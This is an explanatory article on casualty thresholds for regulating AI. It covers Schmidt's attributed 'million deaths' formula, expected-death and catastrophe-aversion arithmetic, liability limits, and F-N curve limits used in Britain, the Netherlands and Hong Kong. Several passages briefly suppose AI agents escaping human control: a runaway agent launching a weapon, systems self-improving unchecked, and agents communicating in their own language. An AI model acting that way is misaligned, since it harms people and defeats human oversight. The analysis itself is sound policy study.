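# Regulating AI by how many people it could kill: how casualty thresholds are set

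## What Schmidt proposed and what a casualty threshold is

A casualty threshold is a number of deaths or serious injuries above which a possible event falls under stricter rules. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works, dams and aircraft have used death tolls for decades, and in the last few years lawmakers have begun to write them into laws on artificial intelligence. The reasoning is that a system whose failure or misuse could kill many people at once deserves closer control than one that could, at worst, mislead or cheat its users. Nobody can count deaths that have not happened, so whoever sets a threshold has to pick a number and then find a way to tell which systems could reach it.

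People credit Eric Schmidt with an informal version of the idea, which is that governments should regulate AI systems able to "kill a million people" and can give less attention to the rest. Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired its parent company, Alphabet. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, and wrote two books on AI with Henry Kissinger.

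The remark cannot be traced to a first source, so its date and setting are unknown. It does not appear in Schmidt's long interview in Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, in the debate transcript on the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026) page, or in the part of a November 2024 podcast where he discusses the dangers of AI. Schmidt speaks in public often, so he may still have said it, but the million figure is best treated as a formula attributed to him. His position has to be established from statements with a known date and place, which are less clear-cut.

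### Schmidt's position from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Schmidt argued on NBC's *Meet the Press* that the government should leave limits on AI to the industry, because nobody outside it knew the technology well enough to set them. He objected to "premature regulation", which he said is "always written in a restrictive way" (Fortune, 2023), and said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries" (quoted in Al-Sibai).

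Less than two weeks later, at a *Wall Street Journal* event in London, he called his concern about AI "existential", saying that "existential risk is defined as many, many, many, many people harmed or killed." He had in mind systems that discover new kinds of biology or find zero-day exploits, which are ways to break into software through flaws its makers don't yet know about. Press accounts differ on what he wanted done. NDTV reported that he called for regulation, but according to Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023), he offered no solution and left the matter as "a broader question for society".

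That definition is odd, because philosophers usually reserve "existential risk" for human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future. Schmidt's version is a casualty threshold with no number specified. He does not seem to expect extinction. When asked in the November 2024 podcast whether AI could be the end of humanity, he said no, and added that people who study biological attacks had told him it would take more than one horrific pandemic. (The wording comes from a machine transcript by Metacast.) So the disasters that worry him are enormous but survivable, and a threshold such as a million would be adequate for them.

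By October 2023 Schmidt had come to favour a larger role for government. At a Harvard forum he spoke of "extreme risks", meaning massive loss of life, if the four leading developers at the time (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic) went without guardrails. Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* reports his view that governments would need to lead with regulation. He also thought it would be "tough" to foresee every misuse, especially of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

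In a 2024 interview with Noema, Schmidt came closest to the idea people now credit to him. He cited biosafety levels 1 to 4, the graded containment rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, as a precedent for agreements on powerful AI training. He then described a two-tier world in which a few extremely powerful computers would sit on an army base, with barbed wire, machine guns and their own nuclear power source, "amid lots of other systems that are far less powerful and more broadly available". He also proposed a "no-surprise rule", under which the United States and China would tell each other before training something completely new at the frontier, much as the nuclear powers track and acknowledge one another's missile launches.

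This resembles the million-deaths proposal in controlling the systems at the top strictly and the rest lightly, but it sorts them by a different criterion. In Schmidt's account, a computer goes on the army base if it has a "capability for autonomous invention" beyond what a government would want to give its competitors, or its own citizens without permission. Deaths are presumably the reason for the restrictions, but nobody counts them to decide which systems to restrict.

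Schmidt returned to the nuclear comparison in the podcast, recalling a visit to a plutonium factory on a base inside another base, each with its own machine guns. He wondered whether some computers would need to be guarded the same way. He thought governments could manage with deterrence and non-proliferation if only a handful of sites in a few countries had such machines. But if the technology proved easy to copy, terrorists could get it too, a problem he called unsolved. A tiered scheme depends heavily on how easily the technology can be copied, because strict rules for the top tier protect nobody once its contents have leaked into the lower tiers.

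He also said people should step in when a system keeps improving itself and nobody knows what it is learning, or when it produces a new model faster than people can check the previous one. He would also unplug agents, meaning AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps, if they began to talk to each other in their own language. A month later, Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reported the same advice about self-improvement: "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". All of these triggers are based on what a system does rather than on a death toll.

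In February 2025 Schmidt again focused on how severe the harm from AI could be. He told the BBC, in *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*, that his fears "are not the ones that most people talk about" and that he talks about "extreme risk". His examples were a "Bin Laden scenario", in which someone uses AI to harm innocent people, and North Korea, Iran or Russia using it to make biological weapons. He supported oversight in the same interview.

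His statements from 2026 give mixed support for regulation. At the museum's debate in March he said there were "a set of red lines", the main one being self-improvement, and predicted "serious regulations" once systems reached that point. He said that if developers failed to shape AI around human values, "we should stop and regulate it". He also insisted that AI companies already operate under American law and under pressure from shareholders and customers, and said of any gaps: "If there's laws that are missing, let's pass them." In a conversation at the Abundance Summit, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed the same month, he called AI development "not stoppable or controllable by any government" or any single company. These views don't quite contradict each other, since one can want rules for the most dangerous forms of a technology that nobody can halt, but the last one gives less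 reason to expect the rules to work. Schmidt also has money at stake. He told the summit that he had started a data center company, and a headline on Fortune's *Eric Schmidt* page refers to his "path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall".

At the summit, Schmidt said it was "not okay" for 13-year-olds to kill themselves because of a chatbot, and that this needed attention "right now". That fits poorly with a threshold of a million deaths, which would not cover suicides that happen one at a time.

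### Four things a rule can measure

Schmidt has also said, according to MIT Sloan, that it is very hard to regulate something if you cannot define what you want. For dangerous AI systems, the choice is whether a rule should measure harm, risk, capability or compute, each of which has a familiar equivalent in road law.

A casualty threshold measures only the severity of harm, meaning how bad an event would be if it happened. In many countries, coach drivers need a licence that is harder to get than a car licence, and one good reason is that a single coach crash can kill fifty people. The licensing office looks at the number of seats without first considering how likely a particular driver is to crash. AI systems have no equivalent of a seat count, so setting a casualty threshold for AI requires another way to estimate the possible death toll.

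A risk threshold sets a limit on severity and probability together. Suppose a road authority closes a mountain pass when the chance of a deadly avalanche rises above a set level, and opens it again when the snow settles. The number of people an avalanche could bury has hardly changed between the two days. The probability has. The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them:

expected deaths per year = probability of the event in a year × deaths if it happens

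An event that would kill a million people and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year amounts to one expected death a year, the same as a machine that kills exactly one person every year. A casualty threshold of a million covers only the first, while a threshold on expected deaths treats them alike. People disagree about whether that is right, and arithmetic can't settle the question. The practical weakness of a threshold on expected deaths is that someone has to estimate the probability. Avalanche forecasters can draw on many winters of records, but there is no record of AI disasters that kill a million people.

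A capability threshold triggers safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, which is used as a proxy for risk. Similarly, the law lets teenagers ride mopeds because mopeds cannot go above a certain speed, which anyone can check on a test track. For an AI model, the equivalent check might be whether it can give a beginner working help with a dangerous virus, or find unknown flaws in widely used software. Schmidt identified the weakness of this approach in the podcast when he asked, "How will you test for things that you don't know they know?" Unlike a moped's top speed, which is a single number, a model's abilities form an open-ended list, and its developers discover some of them only after training.

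A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in operations. Several laws use one to define a frontier model, that is, one of the most capable general-purpose models. Many places similarly use engine size to decide which motorcycles a new rider may ride. An official can read engine size off a specification sheet before the engine is started, and a developer can estimate training compute before training begins. Both measures are imprecise, because two engines of the same size can differ a good deal in speed, and a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same computation. Limiting compute can also hold back progress. At the museum's debate, Schmidt granted that the law could prevent new and untestable abilities by "banning larger models", but said that this would also stop all progress. He preferred to tolerate mistakes and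 have companies fix them quickly.

Compute and capability are both measurable proxies for the harm a rule is meant to prevent. The further a rule moves from deaths towards compute, the easier it is to apply, but the more it will catch harmless systems or miss dangerous ones.

### What "can kill a million people" leaves out

The phrase specifies a severity but no probability, time span, cause or baseline. A regulator would need all four before telling any company what to do.

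A threshold based on how many people a system "can" kill needs a minimum probability, because "can" covers everything from a likely outcome to a barely conceivable one. If a system has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100,000. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is a thousandth of one person, yet both systems "can" kill a million. A strict reading of the word would cover almost any software, since even a translation program might garble a message between two nuclear commanders, while a loose reading would cover nothing until the disaster had happened.

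A limit on the chance of a disaster has no fixed meaning unless it states a period, because a small yearly chance adds up. At one per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in fifty years is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The 
period over which deaths are counted also matters. Road crashes kill more than a million people worldwide every year, nearly all of them in ones and twos, and hardly anybody describes the car as a machine that can kill a million people. The phrase seems to mean a single event, but that is only implied. If deaths can be added up over years and across millions of users, a great many ordinary products fit the description.

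Schmidt has described several ways AI could cause deaths. In the BBC interview, a terrorist or hostile state uses the AI system as a tool to kill. In the Noema interview, he imagines a "runaway agent" that obtains a weapon and launches it, believing it is playing a game. A developer would guard against terrorists by screening users and training the model to refuse certain requests, but neither measure helps much against an agent that acts without a user's instruction. A rule also has to define how large a contribution from the model counts. If a model explains one step of a recipe and a person carries out the other forty, it is far from obvious that the model "can kill" anyone.

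The baseline is what would happen without the system. Schmidt remarked in the podcast that viruses are "relatively easy to make", and if so, some of the danger existed before any AI model. A regulator needs to know the uplift, which is how much the system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools available without it. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people with textbooks and a search engine, and a three-in-a-thousand chance with the model's help. The model then adds two chances in a thousand, or 2,000 expected deaths. If the attacker's chance is the same either way, the model adds nothing, even if its answers look alarming. A system involved in many deaths can also reduce the total compared with the baseline. Driving software that ran every car in the world and halved the number of road deaths would still be involved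 in a million deaths in less than two years, but it would have saved about as many lives.

Whoever sets a baseline also has to specify which version of the system it covers. Schmidt described how training first yields a "raw model", which "knows all sorts of bad things" that its developers then train it not to reveal. He said raw models could already match or beat people at finding zero-day attacks. The same system may therefore be able to do something in the laboratory that it refuses to do for the public. In the Noema interview he worried that "evil people" could strip such protections from open-source models. A regulator who tests only the version with these protections could badly underestimate the danger of a model whose files are free to download.

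Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a recent argument of this type in an interview NBC broadcast on 27 September 2026. He said that AI is "powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths", a thousand times the figure in the Schmidt formula. Knox (2026), in *Bill Gates says AI could cause 'a billion deaths'*, reports that he also urged developers to take more time. Gates was more specific than the formula, though he gave no probability. According to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns Rogue Actors With AI Could Drive a Billion Deaths*, he identified a cause by distinguishing the long-run fear of losing control from the nearer danger of terrorists and hostile states. He also made a claim about uplift, saying that small groups with AI can now attempt work that once took a state's cyber or bioweapons team.

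Gates gave the billion deaths as his reason for having a law, not as a threshold for deciding which models it covers. He wants federal law because "no one believes self-regulation is sufficient", and he considers a kill switch "not enough". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had told NBC three days earlier that each lab should take whatever time it needs on its own, which is close to what Schmidt was saying in May 2023. Gates asked for monitoring of "any sophisticated model", with a record of exactly what people do with it. To decide which models count as sophisticated, an official would need a capability test or a compute figure.

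## Why the size of a single disaster might justify stricter rules

Economists who assess safety policies usually start from expected deaths, which gives large disasters no extra weight. By this measure, a technology with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people is as bad as one that kills exactly one person every year. Over a century, the second technology will kill a hundred people, while the first has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing no one.

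Standard cost-benefit analysis assigns the same value to removing either danger, as Rheinberger and Treich (2016) explain in their review *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. Analysts multiply expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, scaled up to one death. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million at the time, so removing either danger would be worth about $8 million a year.

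The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks judging risks only by expected deaths gets the priorities wrong. He imagined three environmental problems: one is certain to kill 200 people, one has an even chance of killing 400, and one has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths, but Sunstein would deal with the threat to 200 million first. Anyone who agrees with him has to justify that choice by something other than expected deaths.

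### Losses too large to recover from

Sunstein's own reason is that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote, would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200. A large enough disaster would leave survivors without the hospitals, government and neighbours that can help after an ordinary accident, so many more people may die or live badly.

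The US President and Vice President already travel separately because the country would cope much better with losing one of them than with losing both. If each flight has a one-in-100,000 chance of crashing, flying together gives a one-in-100,000 chance of losing both leaders. Flying separately roughly doubles the chance of losing at least one, but cuts the chance of losing both to one in ten billion. The expected number of deaths is the same either way.

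Deaths that happen together aren't always worse than the same number of separate deaths, though. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has an unknown defect. He thought they should all take the same plane, because each person's chance of survival stays the same and some of them are unlikely to be left mourning the others. Whether simultaneous deaths do extra damage depends on who is left and what they needed from the dead.

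A fixed threshold such as a million deaths is hard to defend on grounds of recovery, because a community's ability to recover depends on the share of its people who die. A million people are about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and humanity would recover from their deaths, but they would be a fifth of a country of five million. A threshold based on recovery would therefore be a share of the affected community. The case for such a threshold is strongest well above a million deaths, where whole countries or the species might not recover.

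### When a company cannot pay

A company that must pay for the deaths it causes has a reason to prevent them, but liability beyond what it can pay gives it no further reason. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because they would lose $30,000 either way. An electricity company with $100 million may likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

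In Shavell's model, the best level of care is the one that minimises

cost of care + probability of an accident × harm done

where more care lowers the probability. A company that owns less than the harm it could do, and that isn't especially afraid of risk, minimises something smaller:

cost of care + probability of an accident × company's assets

The difference is large for the two technologies at the start of this section. Suppose courts award $8 million for each death. The maker of the technology that kills one person a year pays $8 million a year, so it will buy a $1 million safeguard that halves the deaths. The other technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people, which would create a liability of $8 trillion. If the company responsible has assets of $10 billion, its expected penalty is only $10,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the probability of the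 disaster would be worth $4 million a year to the public but $5,000 a year to the company, so the company would not buy it for $1 million.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability, because a company that takes proper care avoids liability altogether. Under strict liability, it pays for any accident it causes, so extra care only makes payment less likely. Even under a negligence rule, though, a company with few enough assets will still take too little care.

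One common remedy is to make companies buy liability insurance. The premium reflects the whole expected harm, so a company won't start a dangerous activity unless it is worth that cost. But insurance makes the company more careful only if the insurer can see how careful it is. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, the company gains nothing from better training, and may take less care than when its own $200 million was at risk. The other common remedy, which Shavell (2005) returned to in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, is to admit only companies with enough money. That shuts out some small firms that would have been able and willing to pay for the expected harm.

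Direct safety rules avoid these difficulties by making precautions a condition of operating. Shavell cautions that a regulator has to know which precautions to demand, and that a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may continue an activity whose dangers outweigh its benefits.

Liability stops working once the damages exceed what a company can pay. This is a good argument for stricter rules, and it doesn't require valuing a death in a disaster more highly than a death on its own. But it gives little support to a threshold of a million deaths. At $8 million a death, a company worth $10 billion runs out of money after 1,250 deaths, and a start-up worth $80 million after ten. The limit depends on who owns the system, and any AI developer would reach it well before a million deaths.

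### No second try and no record

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, which works when each failure is small enough to bear and failures happen often enough to learn from. With the technology that kills one person a year, investigators can examine every death, change the design and see within a few decades whether the toll has halved. They can't do this for the one-in-a-million disaster, because the first useful observation would be the disaster itself. Schmidt prefers to tolerate mistakes and have companies fix them quickly, which makes sense for the first kind of danger but would not work for the second.

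The case for strict rules in advance is strongest when the first failure could be both enormous and unlike anything that came before it. If a garden chair collapses once in a million years and breaks someone's wrist, the failure is rare, but the harm is too small to need preventing in advance. A large disaster may also be preceded by smaller accidents of the same kind, which give investigators a chance to learn. They can learn about a possible epidemic from a laboratory leak that infected two people, or about a possible collapse of the power grid from a local blackout.

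Without a record, the probability is also little more than a guess. Suppose analysts put the yearly chance of a million deaths at one in a million, but there is a one per cent chance that they have overlooked something and the true figure is one in a thousand. Counting both possibilities, the danger is about eleven expected deaths a year instead of one, and about ten of those deaths come from the possible mistake. An error in the opposite direction matters much less, because if the disaster is impossible, the analysts have overstated the danger by only one expected death a year.

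A regulator therefore has good reason to demand a margin of safety, particularly for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable" and points out that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. But it is hard to say how large the margin should be, since someone can always imagine a worse mistake. Sunstein argued in 2005 that rich countries spend too much on preventing unlikely disasters because the public overestimates the dangers it dreads, but in 2007 he warned that people often neglect such disasters altogether.

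### Giving large accidents extra weight

A regulator who counts only expected deaths can still add a margin for bad estimates. Catastrophe aversion is the different idea that one event with many deaths should weigh more than the same number of deaths spread over many events, even when everyone knows the probabilities exactly. By Rheinberger and Treich's more general definition, a catastrophe-averse person choosing between two risks with the same expected deaths prefers the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out.

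The usual formula raises the number of deaths N to a power, α (alpha):

weighted harm per year = probability of the event in a year × N^α

With α equal to 1, this is just expected deaths. Above 1 it expresses catastrophe aversion, and below 1 it expresses the opposite attitude, which Rheinberger and Treich call catastrophe acceptance. A single certain death scores 1 whatever the power, because 1 multiplied by itself is still 1. The score of the one-in-a-million disaster changes enormously:

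| α | Weight of an event with a million deaths | Weighted harm per year at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | about 110,000 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 |
| 1.2 | about 16 million | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 trillion | 1 million |

At a power of 1.2, the disaster deserves sixteen times the concern of the steady yearly death. At a power of 2, it deserves a million times the concern, and the two would deserve equal concern only if the chance of the disaster fell to one in a trillion. Some European regulators use a power of this kind to set a line on a graph that limits how often accidents of each size may happen. The choice of power needs a justification because it largely determines the outcome.

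*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from the claim that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one death, which would mean α cannot be below 1. The paper compares this to buying insurance, which is sensible even though the insurer expects to profit, because a large loss does disproportionate harm. On this view, for a risk of global catastrophe to be negligible, the expected number of deaths would have to be considerably below one, and how far below depends on how averse one is to catastrophe.

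Regulators have also appealed to public opinion. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seem to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones do more harm in total. Most later survey results contradict this. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. They classify 13 as showing catastrophe acceptance, three as showing catastrophe aversion and three as mixed.

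In one of the studies, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Sixty-seven per cent thought the separate accidents were worse, and 20 per cent thought the single accident was. The 0.84 in the table comes from a survey by Rheinberger on road accidents, in which people cared more about how often accidents happened than about how many people each one killed. The studies that found aversion include one on nuclear accidents and one with just 22 senior French officials. Some of the officials' answers may have reflected their responsibility for local safety.

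I would be wary of estimating an exponent from any of these surveys, and so are the reviewers. Most of the choices involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, far short of a million. The answers also change with the wording. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two programmes against a disease by the number of people who would die, 78 per cent preferred a gamble to a certain loss of 400 out of 600 lives. When they described the same choice by the number of people saved, 72 per cent preferred the certain result. People may also stop feeling the difference between large numbers, in which case their acceptance of catastrophe is a failure of imagination and a poor guide to policy.

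Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, rejected the formula with any exponent. They argued that no function of the number of deaths can represent the harm an accident does to society, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. A ferry that sinks in a storm may kill 200 people and change little, because the danger is already well known. A leak that kills one technician in a new kind of laboratory may close all similar laboratories if it shows that the containment doesn't work. An AI agent that caused a single death by doing something its developers had thought impossible would be alarming for the same reason.

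This objection is convincing against the formula, but it doesn't weaken the other arguments for strict rules. A company that cannot pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it, however the public would interpret the event. The objection also implies that a regulator who looks only at accidents with many deaths will miss some of the most informative ones.

### Whether each death should count equally

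The ethical objection to catastrophe aversion is that a person who dies alone loses as much as a person who dies with a million others. At a power of 1.5, each death in the million-death disaster weighs as much as 1,000 separate deaths. Suppose a government can either remove the risk of the one-in-a-million disaster or save 500 people a year from dying in separate accidents. The disaster scores 1,000 and the accidents score 500, so a government following the formula would let 500 people die each year to prevent one expected death.

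A defender can reply that the extra weight stands for harm to the survivors, such as the collapse of hospitals or government. That harm is real, but an analyst can estimate it and add it to the deaths. This would show where the harm comes from and avoid giving extra weight to large accidents that do no such damage.

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. In an experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 per cent chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would cut their chance to 5 per cent and leave the 50 southerners at 15 per cent. Ten people would die on average either way, but the unequal division makes the death toll slightly more predictable, so a catastrophe-averse official should choose it. All but one participant chose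 equal doses.

The decision theorist Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that this conflict always arises when people's risks are independent. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, note that later work found exceptions when the risks are linked, and they extend the problem to cases where nobody knows how the risks are linked. In their example, a planner can fully protect two of three buildings from an earthquake and abandon the third, so exactly one collapses. If the planner instead gives each building a two-thirds chance of surviving, the average is still one collapse, but the number could be anything from none to three. Equal treatment makes the total harder to predict, so a planner who cares only about avoiding the worst total will abandon one building.

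### Road traffic as a test case

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, or about 3,200 a day, according to the World Health Organization's release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). Adhiambo (2026), in *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*, reports a higher Global Burden of Disease estimate for 2023. By either estimate, road crashes kill more than a million people a year, but no single crash kills anywhere near that many.

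A rule that counts deaths per event and sets its threshold at a million would leave out road traffic but cover a technology with a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. Measured by expected deaths, the rule seems to target the smaller risk, because the technology would kill an average of one person a year, while road traffic kills more than a million.

The result is less strange if the threshold decides only what kind of control a technology needs. Societies can absorb individual crashes, and most US states made drivers buy liability insurance decades ago, as Shavell noted. Engineers also learn from each crash. WHO recommends a "safe system" approach, in which planners assume that drivers will make mistakes and design roads, vehicles and speed limits so that people survive them. iRAP's *WHO new data* reports that between 2011 and 2025 the number of road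 deaths fell by 9 per cent and the rate per person by 21 per cent, even though the world added more than a billion motor vehicles. Deaths rose by 17 per cent in WHO's African region, but governments could see where their measures were failing. If a technology's first disaster killed a million people, governments would learn that their measures had failed only after those deaths.

The possible size of a single event is a reason to impose controls before anyone uses a technology, while the total death toll is a reason to spend money and effort on reducing it. The formula attributed to Schmidt confuses the two when it gives less attention to systems below the threshold. Road traffic, for example, needs a great deal of attention because of its total toll, even though no single crash is large enough to justify measures like armed guards.

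A rule that counts deaths per technology per year would put road traffic in the strictest tier and miss the rare disaster. The disaster contributes one expected death a year, far below a million, and in almost every year it would kill no one. The rule could catch harms that happen one at a time, such as the chatbot suicides that Schmidt called "not okay", if there were enough of them. But the result would depend on how officials defined each technology. Motorcyclists account for nearly a third of road deaths, so counting motorcycles separately could leave both groups below a million even if the total number of deaths stayed the same.

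Counting deaths per event also requires deciding what counts as one event, which is harder with software. If a faulty update caused 10,000 self-driving cars to crash on the same evening, the police would record thousands of accidents in different places, all with one cause. Rheinberger and Treich deliberately leave open whether the deaths in a catastrophe must share a cause, a time or a place. Lawmakers who write "single incident" into an AI statute need to define the term, because the definition determines whether the company behind the update has crossed the threshold.

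## Limits that pair death tolls with probabilities

Many regulators of hazardous industries set a maximum frequency for each size of death toll. A regulator might tolerate an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years, but one that kills a hundred only once in 10,000 years. Engineers usually check these limits with an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people.

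*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2025, credits an early version of such limits to F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. In 1967 Farmer suggested judging a reactor by how often it might have accidents of each size, measured by the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released rather than by deaths. Because his limit applied to each accident separately, a designer whose worst accident was too frequent could describe it as ten slightly different accidents, each a tenth as frequent, and all ten might pass. An F-N curve closes this loophole by adding together the frequencies of all accidents that reach a given size.

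### How to draw and read an F-N curve

Suppose a chemical works could have four kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency per year | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank fire | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01111 |
| Explosion inside the works | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00111 |
| Explosion that reaches nearby houses | 60 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
| Toxic cloud over the town | 400 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

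An analyst fills in the last column from the bottom. Only the toxic cloud kills 400 people, so F for 400 deaths is the cloud's frequency. Two accidents kill at least 60 people, and their frequencies add up to 0.00011 a year, or about once in 9,000 years. Adding the frequencies of the other two accidents one at a time gives the remaining figures.

The analyst then plots deaths along the bottom of the graph and F up the side, usually on scales where each step multiplies the number by ten. This produces a staircase that descends to the right. Its height at 50 deaths is 0.00011, the combined frequency of the two largest accidents, which are the only ones that kill 50 or more people. A regulator's limit is a line across the same graph, and the works fails if its staircase rises above the line at any point.

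The slope of the line determines how much rarer a larger accident must be. With a slope of −1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, so every accident on the line contributes the same expected deaths, whatever its size. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer. Any slope steeper than −1 reflects catastrophe aversion.

### Canvey Island and the British limit

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, published a much-cited limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001. Under this limit, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. One in 5,000 is 0.0002, so the invented works is within the limit.

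The number comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations stood near people's homes. United Refineries had received planning permission for an oil refinery there in 1973, and a public inquiry later considered whether the government should revoke it. Ministers then asked for a study of the island's existing and proposed plants, according to Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament. Farmer's employer, the Atomic Energy Authority, did the technical work. *Respective Risks of Different Energy Sources*, in the IAEA Bulletin, gives an individual's yearly risk of death from the existing plants as 530 in a million. The proposed plants would have raised it to 920. With improvements, the figures fell to 130 and 140 respectively.

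After Parliament discussed the reports, ministers judged the reduced risk just tolerable, and HSE based its limit on that judgment. The limit therefore reflects what one government accepted for one industrial area, most of which had already been built, rather than a theory of how many deaths a society ought to accept.

HSE described its criteria as guidelines for people to interpret "with commonsense", said some were under review, and called the F-N method "not without its drawbacks". It also warned that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

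The limit still affects what companies must do. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, a company above the limit, in the "intolerable" region, must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost". A company in the region below must still show that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). By 2009, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites were over the limit. HSE's limits on the risk to any one person, by contrast, "rarely bite", because most industries do much better than they require.

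HSE uses a stricter test for new houses near a chemical plant. It generally advises against building them if a typical resident would face a yearly risk of death above ten in a million. HSE reasons that refusing permission can cost far less than making an existing plant or neighbourhood safer. The same reasoning could support a stricter limit for an AI model before release than for one that hospitals and power companies already depend on.

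### The Dutch and Hong Kong limits

The Dutch limit for hazardous sites falls much more steeply. Its usual form, for accidents with at least ten deaths, is

F = 0.001 / N² per year

The Dutch limit allows an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills a hundred or more at most once in ten million years. This limit corresponds to a power of 2 in the formula for catastrophe aversion, one of the strongest versions in the earlier table. The invented works passes the British test, but at 60 deaths its risk is about 400 times the Dutch limit.

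The Dutch Parliament made the limit non-mandatory in the 1990s, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Societal Risk Criteria And Pipelines* (2012). Part of the reason may be that a line that steep is hard to meet in a crowded country with a large chemical industry. Local permitting agencies remained responsible for keeping risks below the limit, but they could waive it. The Netherlands kept its separate rules on the risk to each individual, which set the distance between hazardous materials and the public.

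Hong Kong's planning guidelines use a slope of −1, like the usual extension of the British limit, but their line is ten times lower, at 0.001/N. They also add a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths, which makes any larger accident unacceptable down to a frequency of one in a billion a year, where the official chart stops. Even this rule needs a minimum probability, and a regulator would need one too to apply the phrase "can kill a million people".

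Of the limits discussed here, Hong Kong's cut-off is the closest to a pure casualty threshold. HSE accepts the principle behind it, that society finds some consequences "too extreme, however small the likelihood", but its own limit has no cut-off. Hong Kong uses its guidelines to make sure that senior officials make any decision to depart from them. That seems a sensible way to use a cut-off when nobody can justify its exact position.

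The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reviewed practice in seven EU countries and found significant differences in both the criteria for acceptable risk and the methods of analysis. Industrial accidents differ far less between neighbouring countries, so political choice and administrative habit must account for much of the variation.

### What the limits would allow for a million deaths

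HSE set a single point, so anyone who wants to apply its limit to other death tolls has to choose a slope. The usual choice is −1, which keeps the frequency multiplied by the deaths constant:

F × N = 50 / 5,000 = 0.01

Dividing 0.01 by a million gives one in 100 million a year. The Dutch formula divides 0.001 by a million squared, which gives one in a million billion (10¹⁵) a year.

| Deaths (N) | British limit extended at slope −1 | Hong Kong limit | Dutch limit | British limit divided by Dutch |
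|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | Above the cut-off | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10 million |

The last column is always ten times the number of deaths. The factor of ten comes from the heights of the two lines, and the rest comes from their slopes, which account for a millionfold difference at a million deaths.

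The slope hardly matters near the point that HSE chose. Changing it from −1 to −2 would halve the permitted frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. But at a million deaths, the same change would reduce the permitted frequency from one in 100 million to one in two trillion. A limit extended this far depends mostly on the slope, which HSE never included in its criterion.

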